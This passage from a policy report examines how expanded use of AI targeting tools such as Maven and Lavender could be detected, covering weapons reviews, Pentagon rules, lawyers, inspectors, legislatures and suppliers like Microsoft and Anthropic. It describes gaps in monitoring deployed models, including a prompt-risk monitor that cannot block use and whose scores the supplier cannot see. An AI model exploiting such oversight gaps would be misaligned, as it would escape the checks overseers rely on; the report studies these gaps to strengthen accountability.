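| Directive 3000.09 | Development or fielding of certain autonomous weapons | Design, tests and intended targets | Yes for those weapons, no for decision support |
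| Software purchasing rules | Planning milestones | Programme plans | No clear trigger |
| Lawyer in the targeting cell | A proposed strike | One target's file | Only if the target falls outside current orders |
| Review after a strike | Usually a report of civilian deaths | One strike | No |
| Inspector general | A complaint, a request or the inspector's own plan | Classified records | Only if somebody raises it |
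| Legislature | Required reports, leaks, members' questions | Briefings and budgets | Rarely |

### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. "Means" roughly covers equipment, and "method" covers the way forces use it.

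The United States and Israel, whose AI targeting is the best documented, have not joined the protocol, though the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy. Ukraine and Russia are both parties. States don't have to publish their reviews, and Malik and colleagues note that no state has disclosed one for an AI-driven cyber tool. A review could alert officials to a change of use, but outsiders probably wouldn't hear about it.

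Lawyers disagree about whether decision support systems need legal review. On the narrow view, a bomb does the damage and a person decides where it goes, so the software is more like a map or a pair of binoculars. Requiring review of everything that informs an attack would mean reviewing even spreadsheets. On the broad view, software that helps determine who is attacked is part of the means or method of warfare, because its errors affect whether forces can tell fighters from civilians. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly argues that the US government should treat software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

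The broad view is more convincing for Lavender because, as Israeli officers describe it, a score could be nearly the only evidence against a man. It is less convincing for software that marks tanks in a photograph an analyst will examine anyway. Militaries also have some freedom to choose the label that determines whether a system is reviewed as a weapon. The Israeli army calls Lavender "simply a database", which few lawyers would review as a weapon. An American general who commanded Maven's main Army user, however, agreed that Maven was a weapons system.

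A new use of a system that has already passed review may not require another review. In its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review modified weapons as well as new ones. This advice is easy to apply when engineers add a sensor, but harder when only the orders change. For example, lawyers might approve software for finding members of an armed group, and the army might at first use it only against commanders. If new orders then allow attacks on junior fighters, the software is the same and its approved purpose already covers them. A lawyer could argue that the wider practice is a new method of warfare and so needs its own review. Others would reply that lawyers already check orders and strikes separately.

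A lower cut-off score is a stronger reason for a new review because it changes the tool's error rate. In the earlier invented example of a million people, loosening the cut-off raised the share of civilians on the list from 6% to 29%. A legal opinion based on the first figure would be of little use to a commander whose list had the second. Reviewers could avoid this problem by approving a range of scores, target categories and places, and requiring staff to return to them before going outside it. The approval would also serve as a scope baseline.

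### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon already has a rule of this kind for some autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that version in January 2023. Under the 2023 version, certain weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. An approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, mission, operating environment or intended targets change substantially. Engineers must also retest modified systems to check that their safety features still work.

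If officials had approved a drone that finds and attacks radars by itself, the Army would probably need their approval again before setting it to attack lorries. But it would not need their approval for Maven to recommend the same lorries to an officer, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems.

A lawyer might argue that the directive covers Maven as part of a semi-autonomous weapon system. That category includes weapons that find, track and prioritise targets for an operator, who then selects which to attack. The directive's design and testing rules would then apply, but semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior approval, so a change of targets would still not send Maven back to senior officials.

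Officials have also made little use of the senior review. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Few weapons may have qualified, or officials may have interpreted the exemptions generously.

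The directive may already have changed again. On 5 June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum had told agencies to list their high-impact uses of AI every year, and inspectors could have compared each year's lists to spot new uses. NSPM-11 orders officials to write a new governance policy, which may or may not require such a list.

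A week after NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision to its autonomous weapons policy that sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). He was concerned about American troops and allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The 90-day deadline for the update passed on 3 September, and it is unclear from public sources whether the Pentagon met it.

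Congress may extend the directive to decision support. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the House committee's proposal to cover mission planning would be a "big change". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the definitions rather than rewriting them completely, and questions whether the current ones are precise enough for different kinds of target groups. Extending the directive would help detect mission expansion only if the rule on changed targets also applied to decision support. Otherwise, officials might review Maven only once.

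### The rules for buying software

The military could also set limits on a tool when buying it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, June 2026) examined whether the Pentagon's standard process for buying software would make a programme office set such limits. Lugo and Davis invented two programmes and traced both through the planning stage. One, partly modelled on Maven, combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other plans fuel-efficient flights using fixed rules and established data. Comparing the two helped to separate problems specific to AI from general vagueness in the purchasing rules.

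The study covered five planning problems: data, testing, cybersecurity, maintenance after fielding, and human oversight. For each, one of the researchers judged whether the rules and supporting guidance gave explicit, partial or no usable direction. For the targeting programme, the researcher rated the direction explicit on testing and partial on the other four problems. The same rules were generally adequate for the flight planner.

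Lugo and Davis found plenty of high-level policy on human oversight but no fixed step for verifying it. The main instruction for software purchases lets a programme leave the planning stage without anyone confirming that the targeting system makes meaningful human oversight technically possible. They warn that the military could field a system without documented limits on its use. Without that written baseline, later reviewers would struggle to show that the system's use had expanded.

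The maintenance rules have a similar gap. They support monitoring after purchase, but they don't clearly specify when a changed model or changed conditions require a new authorisation. Staff might therefore treat a retrained model as a routine software update. They could miss a new target category even more easily, because adding one may not require an update.

Lugo and Davis studied written rules, which they collected in November 2025. They did not examine any real programme, and a careful programme manager could add every missing step voluntarily. Only one person did the coding, so a second expert might have given different ratings. Lugo and Davis propose a separate track for AI programmes, with written triggers for retraining and re-authorisation. The track would be much better at catching mission expansion if those triggers included new target categories and theatres.

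### Lawyers in the targeting cell

A military lawyer who reviews a proposed strike can catch some expansion that no one ordered before anyone is hurt. If the file describes a junior fighter and the orders allow attacks only on commanders, the lawyer can object. This works only if the file is accurate and the lawyer has time to read it.

A lawyer reviewing a proposed strike compares the target with the orders in force. After the Israeli army widened its orders in October 2023, a lawyer reviewing a strike on a junior fighter would have found that the fighter's rank no longer ruled it out. The lawyer could still have objected that too many civilians would die, but not that junior fighters were a new category of target.

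Objections have more effect when they are made to the order itself. In Afghanistan, General Ramms called the order to kill drug producers illegal, and NATO later required an investigation of each case. Ramms had seen the order and was senior enough to dispute it, which would be much harder for a captain advising a night shift.

Lawyers may also worry about their careers. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. He said he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not act as "roadblocks". The dismissals give junior lawyers a reason to hesitate before challenging an order from senior leaders, though they don't show that any lawyer has since approved an unlawful strike.

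### Reviews after a strike

The routine damage assessment after a strike does not establish who died. That usually takes a separate review, which often depends on someone reporting civilian deaths.

In its 2024 investigation of the war in Gaza, The New York Times found that Israeli reviews after strikes rarely counted the civilian dead, and that warnings from American officers had little effect. The army denies ignoring the results of its strikes. Without counts of civilian deaths, headquarters could not have compared the actual toll with what planners expected, or learned whether attacks on junior fighters were killing more civilians per target than attacks on commanders.

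The Israeli army can investigate quickly when it chooses to. In April 2024 its strikes killed seven workers from World Central Kitchen, an international aid group. The army announced its findings within days and dismissed two officers. Most Palestinian families had far less international support in demanding a review.

The U.S. military could have learned that Maven had begun to prompt strikes when it reviewed the 2019 attack at Barisha. A thorough reviewer would have asked what first drew attention to Barakat's vehicle, and the answer was Maven. The military never released the results of its second review, so the public doesn't know whether anyone asked.

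A detailed inquiry can explain why people misread a target. After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law but identified confirmation bias and communication failures. But an inquiry into one strike can miss mission expansion, which may be visible only across many strikes. To find it, reviewers would need to record whether software proposed each target and what category the target was in, and someone would have to compare those records across strikes.

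The findings also have to reach someone who can act on them. Just Security noted in July that, according to recent reporting, commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the school strike at Minab.

### Inspectors general and the shrinking safety offices

An inspector general can investigate after a complaint, at the request of Congress or on their own initiative, and can read classified records. An inspector is therefore one of the few people who can compare a tool's current orders with its original purpose.

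In January 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general published an evaluation of how Project Maven monitored and managed its contracts. By then, the XVIII Airborne Corps had spent more than a year experimenting with Maven for targeting. An evaluation of contracts can show whether suppliers delivered what they promised without examining how soldiers used it.

An inspector the president can fire is also in a weak position to challenge an expansion the president wants. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen inspectors at other agencies.

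The Pentagon's civilian harm offices are better placed to see patterns than a single investigation is, because they work across many operations. Their staff help commanders understand where civilians are, assess reports of harm and pass on lessons. If a new target category led to more deaths in family homes, for example, they might notice before anyone read the targeting orders.

These offices have lost much of their capacity since early 2025, although their legal and policy basis survives on paper, according to Just Security. The Trump administration tried to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine, but a defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the law requires the centre to exist and only Congress can change that (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*). Central Command, which ran the campaign in Iran, reportedly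 had only one person left on its civilian harm team by October 2026.

In May 2025 Hegseth also ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently assesses whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The order left it with 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff. He said the cut would remove duplicated work. Testers would not normally notice that a unit had started using a tool on new targets, but they could show that the tool performed badly in a new theatre. Little is public about how much the smaller office has tested AI targeting tools.

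### What legislators learn

Congress has examined a widening target list before, in a 2009 Senate staff report on drug traffickers in Afghanistan. NATO had already publicly agreed to pursue drug networks, so the staff mainly revealed how that decision worked in practice.

Legislators can also examine strikes in secret. Senator Dianne Feinstein, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote in 2012 that its staff had held 28 monthly meetings to review records of drone strikes. The staff could therefore have noticed a change in the CIA's targets, but they could not have told the public. The public first learned of signature strikes from newspapers.

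Public hearings give legislators much less information. On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives that cannot write legislation, held one on military AI. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and nobody from the Pentagon. The witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). But none of them was there to answer for what Maven's orders allowed. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still suggesting what legislators should ask Pentagon officials about AI targeting.

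Existing law requires several reports that come close to the subject. The annual defence acts oblige the Pentagon to:

- report each year on civilian casualties from American operations, under the act for 2018;
- tell the defence committees within 30 days when it changes Directive 3000.09, under the act for 2024;
- report each year until 2029 on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, under the act for 2025.

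The casualty report does not have to record whether software proposed a target, and the other two duties concern autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could give Maven a new target category without triggering any of these duties.

The 2027 defence bill could cover more. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported on the Senate version in July. According to Just Security, that version covers military AI used in targeting and would require a review of whether each system's design allows for human oversight. This would supply much of what Lugo and Davis found missing. Each system would also need another review before fielding, with an updated legal review.

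The Senate and House versions would also have the Pentagon collect reports of AI incidents. These reports could easily miss mission expansion, because software can do an unapproved job without failing. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include robust safeguards in the bill.

### A notice within 72 hours

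Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous cyber weapons. The notice would confirm that officials had established who was responsible and weighed the expected harm. It would also describe the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects. The committee could question the reviewers in private and publish a redacted summary. If the government failed to notify the committee, a separate reporting duty would apply.

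The proposal covers offensive systems that can act without a person approving each operation. It would not apply to Maven or Lavender, because they are not cyber weapons and a person formally approves each strike. Even for covered systems, the 72 hours run from the decision to deploy, so a later change of targets would not clearly require another notice. A version for decision support would need to start a new 72-hour period whenever the target scope changed, so that the committee could compare each notice with the last.

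Most oversight committees could not legally receive such a notice today. Malik and colleagues examined six, in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and concluded that at most one could. The laws that give these committees access to secrets often exclude particular ongoing operations. India's defence committee has no comparable legal right to classified operational briefings.

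Legislators may not want to do this work either. Political scientists have long argued that legislators prefer to wait for complaints, because searching for problems takes a lot of time and effort. Malik and colleagues hope that a dated notice would turn an open-ended search into a limited task, but they admit they have not settled whether legislators would do it.

A short deadline would have a precedent in the United States, where the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations, including some lethal ones outside declared war zones.

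### The case for secrecy and speed

Officers have good reasons to resist some of these checks. If an enemy learned that its money changers were now targets, they could move or hide before the first strike. Senator Gillibrand's bill would let the Pentagon delay telling Congress about some high-consequence uses of AI when immediate disclosure could endanger national security. A committee in the capital may also know much less about the battlefield than the commander whose orders it questions.

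The speed of legal review is another concern. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents is unlikely to be useful against a competitor such as China, because the pace and scale would be so different. In the war with Iran, American and Israeli forces struck 17,000 targets in 40 days, or about 425 a day, according to an Airwars count cited by Just Security. At 15 minutes per target, legal review would take about 106 hours of work a day, or 14 lawyers working eight-hour shifts. Two large militaries could provide that many lawyers for planned strikes, but 15 minutes could be too long for a missile launcher that is about to move.

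These arguments are much stronger against checking every strike than against checking changes of scope. A force may attack hundreds of targets a day, but its headquarters will probably change the rules on who may be attacked far less often. Staff could send a copy of each order changing those rules to a cleared inspector or committee without delaying the order. The Senate's closed reviews of drone strikes suggest that legislators can handle such material without publishing it, although each extra reader adds some risk of a leak.

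To find unordered expansion, inspectors would still need logs, strike reports or people willing to talk.

### Support grades

Weapons reviews get the middle grade if lawyers repeat them when a tool's use changes. Maven's move from intelligence into targeting, which had begun by 2019, was such a change. A repeat review could have examined it, but no public evidence shows that one caught it.

Directive 3000.09 and the software purchasing rules get the lowest grade because no known case has tested the directive's rule on changed targets, and the study of the purchasing rules used a hypothetical programme.

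Lawyers in targeting cells get the middle grade because some units in Gaza reportedly skipped required checks, and a lawyer who read the files could have noticed. Reviews after strikes, civilian harm offices and inspectors general also get the middle grade. At Barisha, a reviewer could have found the part that software played, but the public learned of it from a journalist.

Legislative inquiries also get the middle grade. The Senate's work on Afghanistan is the best precedent, but it concerned a list that people compiled without AI. Notification within 72 hours gets the lowest grade because no legislature has tried it for these systems.

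All these grades would be lower for expansion ordered from the top. Lawyers and investigators inside a military mostly judge conduct against its current orders, so an order that widens the range of targets also changes the standard they apply. To catch this expansion, someone outside the chain of command has to see both the old order and the new one.

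## Can the companies that supply the software see how it is used?

Suppliers can usually see how much of their software a military uses, but they can seldom see what it is used for. They are outside the chain of command, so an order that widens the range of targets does not change the terms they set for its use. But they rarely see orders or target lists, and on a classified network they may see almost nothing. Microsoft reported in May 2025 that it had found no misuse by the Israeli military, but it found some that September, after journalists had published the details.

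### What reaches the supplier

A company that rents out computing power can see from its billing records which services each customer bought, how much data the customer stores and in which country. Abraham found from leaked commercial records that dozens of Israeli army units had bought services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and that sales had risen steeply during the war in Gaza.

A company can't tell from its billing records what a customer's files contain. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. That is enough for about 200 million hours of recorded calls or, at 2 gigabytes an hour, nearly 6 million hours of drone video, and the bill would show the same volume for either.

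Prompts, the instructions that users give a language model, reveal much more, but only some suppliers can read them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, compares two versions of Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or change or switch off a model after delivering it.

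| Where the software runs | What the supplier can usually see | Can the supplier cut it off? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own online service | Billing, accounts and sometimes prompts | Yes |
| The customer's area of the supplier's cloud | Billing, storage volumes and settings, but not files if the supplier keeps its privacy promises | Yes |
| The customer's own servers, or another company's cloud | The sale and any requests for help | Rarely |
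| A classified network | Feedback that the customer chooses to share | Not in the case of Claude Gov |

Some expansions would not show up even in a detailed bill. Suppose a targeting cell rents a cloud service to score a million phones every night. If the cell lowers its cut-off score from 90 to 70, more phones pass, but the service does the same work for the same price. A move to a new theatre is easier to notice, because the cell has to load new data and may open new accounts. Suppliers are therefore more likely to spot a new source of data than a new kind of target.

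Palantir may be better placed, because officers view targets in its Maven software. Its engineers could in principle notice a new category of target, but little is public about what they can see once the software is running on classified networks.

### Unit 8200 and Azure

In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Israel's Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Sariel wanted a separate area of Microsoft's Azure cloud platform for intelligence that the army's own servers could not hold. The unit had been able to store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects before it began using Azure in 2022, which let it store those of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. +972 Magazine investigated the project with Local Call and The Guardian, relying on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked Microsoft documents.

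In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on companies' supply chains could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. A customer worried about such restrictions has a reason to tell its supplier as little as possible about how it uses the software.

By the spring of 2025, Microsoft's employees and the public were asking whether its products had helped the Israeli army harm civilians. The company reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms.

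The Guardian, +972 and Local Call published their investigation on 6 August. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and said that its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting elements of The Guardian's reporting and had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that the Israeli unit used.

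The cut-off probably came too late to disrupt the unit. GeekWire cites reports in The Guardian that Unit 8200 moved the data within days of the August article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Berger (2025) writes in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that Israeli military officials told reporters the unit had backed up the data and the army had lost no capability.

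Several of the investigation's sources defended the project, saying it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. After publication, the IDF said that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found seven weeks later.

Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June 2026 (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*). It promised to make stricter checks before signing national security contracts and to look more closely at employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. It also plans to review its policies as projects and events change, give staff more guidance, and promote a channel for raising concerns anonymously, but none of the announced measures lets it read a customer's files.

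### What Microsoft examined and what it could not see

For the May statement, the reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. For the second review, they examined Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Neither Microsoft, Covington nor its technical advisers opened any of the Israeli ministry's content, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The reviewers found evidence that included information on the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

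Microsoft presumably already had many of those storage records in May, since the unit had been using Azure for about three years. But the first review looked for signs that the technology had harmed people, which storage figures would not show. The August article claimed that the army was keeping a population's phone calls on European servers, which gave the reviewers something specific to check. Smith acknowledged that some of The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its customer privacy commitments.

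In May Microsoft had also said that it had no visibility into software that customers run on their own servers, or into the Israeli defence ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. Its finding of "no evidence" therefore applied to only part of the military's computing, and nobody had looked at the files in that part.

Some Microsoft employees may have known more than the company's leaders. Hasnain's *‘A million calls an hour’* quotes The Guardian, which reported that leaked documents suggested Microsoft's engineers understood that the unit would store raw intelligence, including audio files. An Israeli intelligence source said the unit wasn't supposed to tell Microsoft's staff exactly what the project was, but that the staff could easily guess.

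Microsoft says it never knew the unit was using its services to spy on civilians. Both accounts could be true if engineers in Israel did not tell headquarters. The plan to review security clearances may be a response to this problem, because an employee with a foreign clearance can learn things that the law forbids him to tell his employer.

### Surveillance, and a reported link to strikes

The breach Microsoft found was mass surveillance. The company has not found that anyone used Azure to choose a target, and it said in June 2026 that its factual findings had not changed. The evidence linking Azure to strikes comes from three Israeli intelligence sources, who told +972 Magazine that officers had used the stored calls to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. EFF, an American digital rights group, goes further than these sources by describing Azure as helping to power AI-driven targeting systems.

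If those sources are right, the use of the calls probably expanded. Sariel became interested in mass surveillance during a wave of stabbings in 2015, many of them by teenagers whom the security services had never suspected, and he wanted to predict such attacks. Planning an air strike is a different decision, and recordings of people under no suspicion would have become a new source of data for it. It is not public who approved that change, if anyone did.

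Microsoft might have found no breach even if it had known about the strikes. Its terms prohibit harming people unlawfully, so the army could argue that a lawful air strike complied with them. The rule Microsoft did enforce, its ban on mass surveillance, was much clearer.

### Google's algorithms after Google left

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting Project Maven because of the contract's purpose. They had no records of how the military was using the software. Google told reporters that its software flagged images for people to review and was only for non-offensive uses. It then decided not to renew the contract, which ended in 2019, but its algorithms stayed in use.

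A company can switch off a service it hosts, but not a model it has handed over. By leaving, Google also gave up most of its chances to learn about later uses. In the Barisha attack, which took place the year the contract ended, a Maven alert led to a strike, so the alert is hard to call non-offensive. Public accounts do not establish whether the algorithm behind the alert was Google's.

The employees had good reason to worry that the Pentagon would use Maven for targeting. The Army began testing it for that purpose two years after their protest. But their letter was a prediction, so it doesn't show that a supplier's staff can detect a change in how the software is used once the military has it.

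### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's limits were more specific than Microsoft's. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

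Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Hegseth held that the military needed the models for every lawful purpose and that a supplier must not have a veto over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company could try to disable or alter Claude during a war. He also said that in December 2025 Anthropic had proposed that officials call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on a phone call to a company during a battle.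 But such calls would have been useful for detecting mission expansion, because they could have left a record of each exception outside the Pentagon.

On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had six months to phase them out. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude it from sensitive systems. He did so under two separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and courts have reached different conclusions about them.

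A federal judge in California ruled on 27 August that the designation under the first law was unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a "backdoor" into deployed models.

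The designation under the second law still stands. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, the judges considered the financial harm to one company less serious than having courts manage the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The vote was two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that having Claude in its systems posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

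On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon is allowed to keep Claude out of its supply chain.

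The evidence in the California case indicates that Anthropic would have found it very hard to catch a breach of its own limits. The limits existed only in the contract, and the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Its lack of access to deployed models helped defeat the government's claim that it might sabotage one, but also prevented it from monitoring them.

An Anthropic executive once asked another Pentagon supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael cited the question as one of the reasons for treating Anthropic as a risk, although Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Other suppliers may decide it is safer not to ask how their software is used.

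Anthropic's two limits would not have covered most mission expansion anyway. Central Command says people made the final decisions on strikes in Iran. If so, Claude's reported work inside Maven was probably not autonomous warfare, and an order adding a new category of target would not have changed that.

### Should a contract set the limits?

A contract has some advantages as a scope baseline because it is written and dated, and a copy exists outside the military. Lugo and Davis found that the Pentagon could field targeting software without documented limits, and a contract could document those limits. A customer who wants to use the software in a way the contract forbids also has to ask for a change, which alerts the supplier. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses, the company learned that the military wanted more freedom, but not what it planned to do with it.

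Contracts that allow "any lawful use" lack these advantages. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put that wording into every contract for AI services. An army that moved from attacking commanders to attacking junior fighters, as Israel's did in October 2023, would not break such a contract unless the attacks were illegal.

The main objection to stricter terms is that companies should not police a state's lawful decisions. Voters cannot remove a company's managers, who know little about any particular operation and may care more about publicity or profit than about the war. A company that hosts a service could also cut it off when soldiers' lives depend on it. Berger warns that if such cut-offs became common, security agencies might avoid private suppliers altogether. He also asks which software a company would restrict, since even Word and Excel can help an agency run a surveillance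 programme.

But Berger also thinks suppliers can be a necessary check. Courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and after the intelligence failure of October 2023, Unit 8200 had strong reasons to collect more data. He suggests that companies publish clear policies and that lawmakers consider whether governments should have a say in decisions to cut off a service.

The objection applies much more strongly to letting a company decide than to having it write down limits. From its tests, a supplier may know better than the customer which jobs its software does reliably, and Amodei argued against autonomous warfare mostly on those grounds. But a supplier has no special knowledge of whether a money changer is a lawful target. A contract could therefore list the uses that the supplier has tested and require the military to tell an inspector general, rather than the company, when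 it goes beyond them. That would leave the decision with the state and create a record of the change.

A supplier can build a monitoring tool without seeing what it records, as with Claude Gov's monitor. An inspector with security clearance could read the risk scores on the government's side. But the scores might not reveal a new target category, because a prompt about a lorry may look no more harmful than one about a missile launcher.

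If only one company insists on limits, it may lose the work. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. By June the Pentagon was saying that Grok had contributed to Maven's targeting work, and Unit 8200 had reportedly turned to Amazon after its dispute with Microsoft. A law requiring every supplier's contract to state the uses for which the software has been tested would remove the advantage of choosing the least demanding supplier.

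### Support grades

Monitoring by a company that hosts the software gets the middle grade. Microsoft's business records contained evidence of Unit 8200's use of Azure, but the company confirmed the breach of its terms of service only after journalists had reported it. Monitoring of software on classified or sealed systems gets the lowest grade, because there is no known case of a supplier having enough access to notice a change in use.

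Contract limits also get the middle grade. Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance gave the company a standard for judging what the unit had done, but the ban did not reveal the unit's actions.

Reports by a supplier's own staff also get the middle grade. Some of Microsoft's employees reportedly understood what the unit was storing, but no public evidence shows that they alerted the company's leaders before the journalists did.

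## How much can soldiers, journalists and casualty records reveal?

Soldiers and journalists have revealed most of the known cases of mission expansion, including the wider orders and looser checks in Gaza. But their accounts often come years late and rarely establish who approved the change. Casualty records can show that strikes have become deadlier, but not whether software contributed.

### How the known cases came out

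Most cases became public because insiders talked to reporters. Intelligence officers described Lavender to Abraham, and unnamed officials disclosed the CIA's signature strikes. In a book based on interviews, Manson revealed Maven's part in the Barisha raid. Leaked documents showed that NATO's target list in Afghanistan included lower-ranking targets.

Officials occasionally volunteer information. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for a wave of strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) calls this the US military's first such public declaration about individual strikes. By then the Army had been trying out Maven in targeting for more than three years.

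| Change | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide use of Lavender in Gaza | October 2023 | April 2024 | About 6 months |
| Israel's order widening its targets | October 2023 | December 2024 | About 14 months |
| Unit 8200's storage of calls on Microsoft's cloud | 2022 | August 2025 | About 3 years |
| Maven's part in the attack at Barisha | October 2019 | March 2026 | Over 6 years |

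Officers could describe the army's new practice within weeks of the October 2023 change, but reporters took another year to establish what the order behind it said and when the army issued it. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* notes that the magazine had reported by November 2023 that the army was accepting more civilian deaths.

The delay is probably shorter when more people know about a change. Hundreds of intelligence officers looked for targets in Gaza, whereas few people knew at the time that the US military was using Maven in Syria. The table makes disclosure look faster than it is because it leaves out changes that are still secret.

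The Lavender article appeared about six months into the air campaign in Gaza, already too late to affect the most intense bombing, which came in the first two months.

### What each investigation can prove

The New York Times reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for its investigation of Gaza. Abraham had six sources on Lavender. Manson conducted more than 200 interviews, according to W. W. Norton's page for her book, *Project Maven* (2026).

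| Investigation | Good evidence of | Weak evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times on Gaza | What the orders said, and how practice varied between units | Why software picked out a particular person |
| Abraham on Lavender | What six officers did and saw | How common it was across the army |
| Manson on Maven | How the project grew and what its leaders wanted | How many strikes it influenced |

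The Times reporters could compare what soldiers told them with written records, and they confirmed the orders with officers who knew their content, so they could give the hour of the October order, 1 p.m. They also reported how many people supported each claim. For example, 11 officers and officials said the air force went through much of its list of vetted targets within days, and five said officers were encouraged to propose a certain number of new ones each day.

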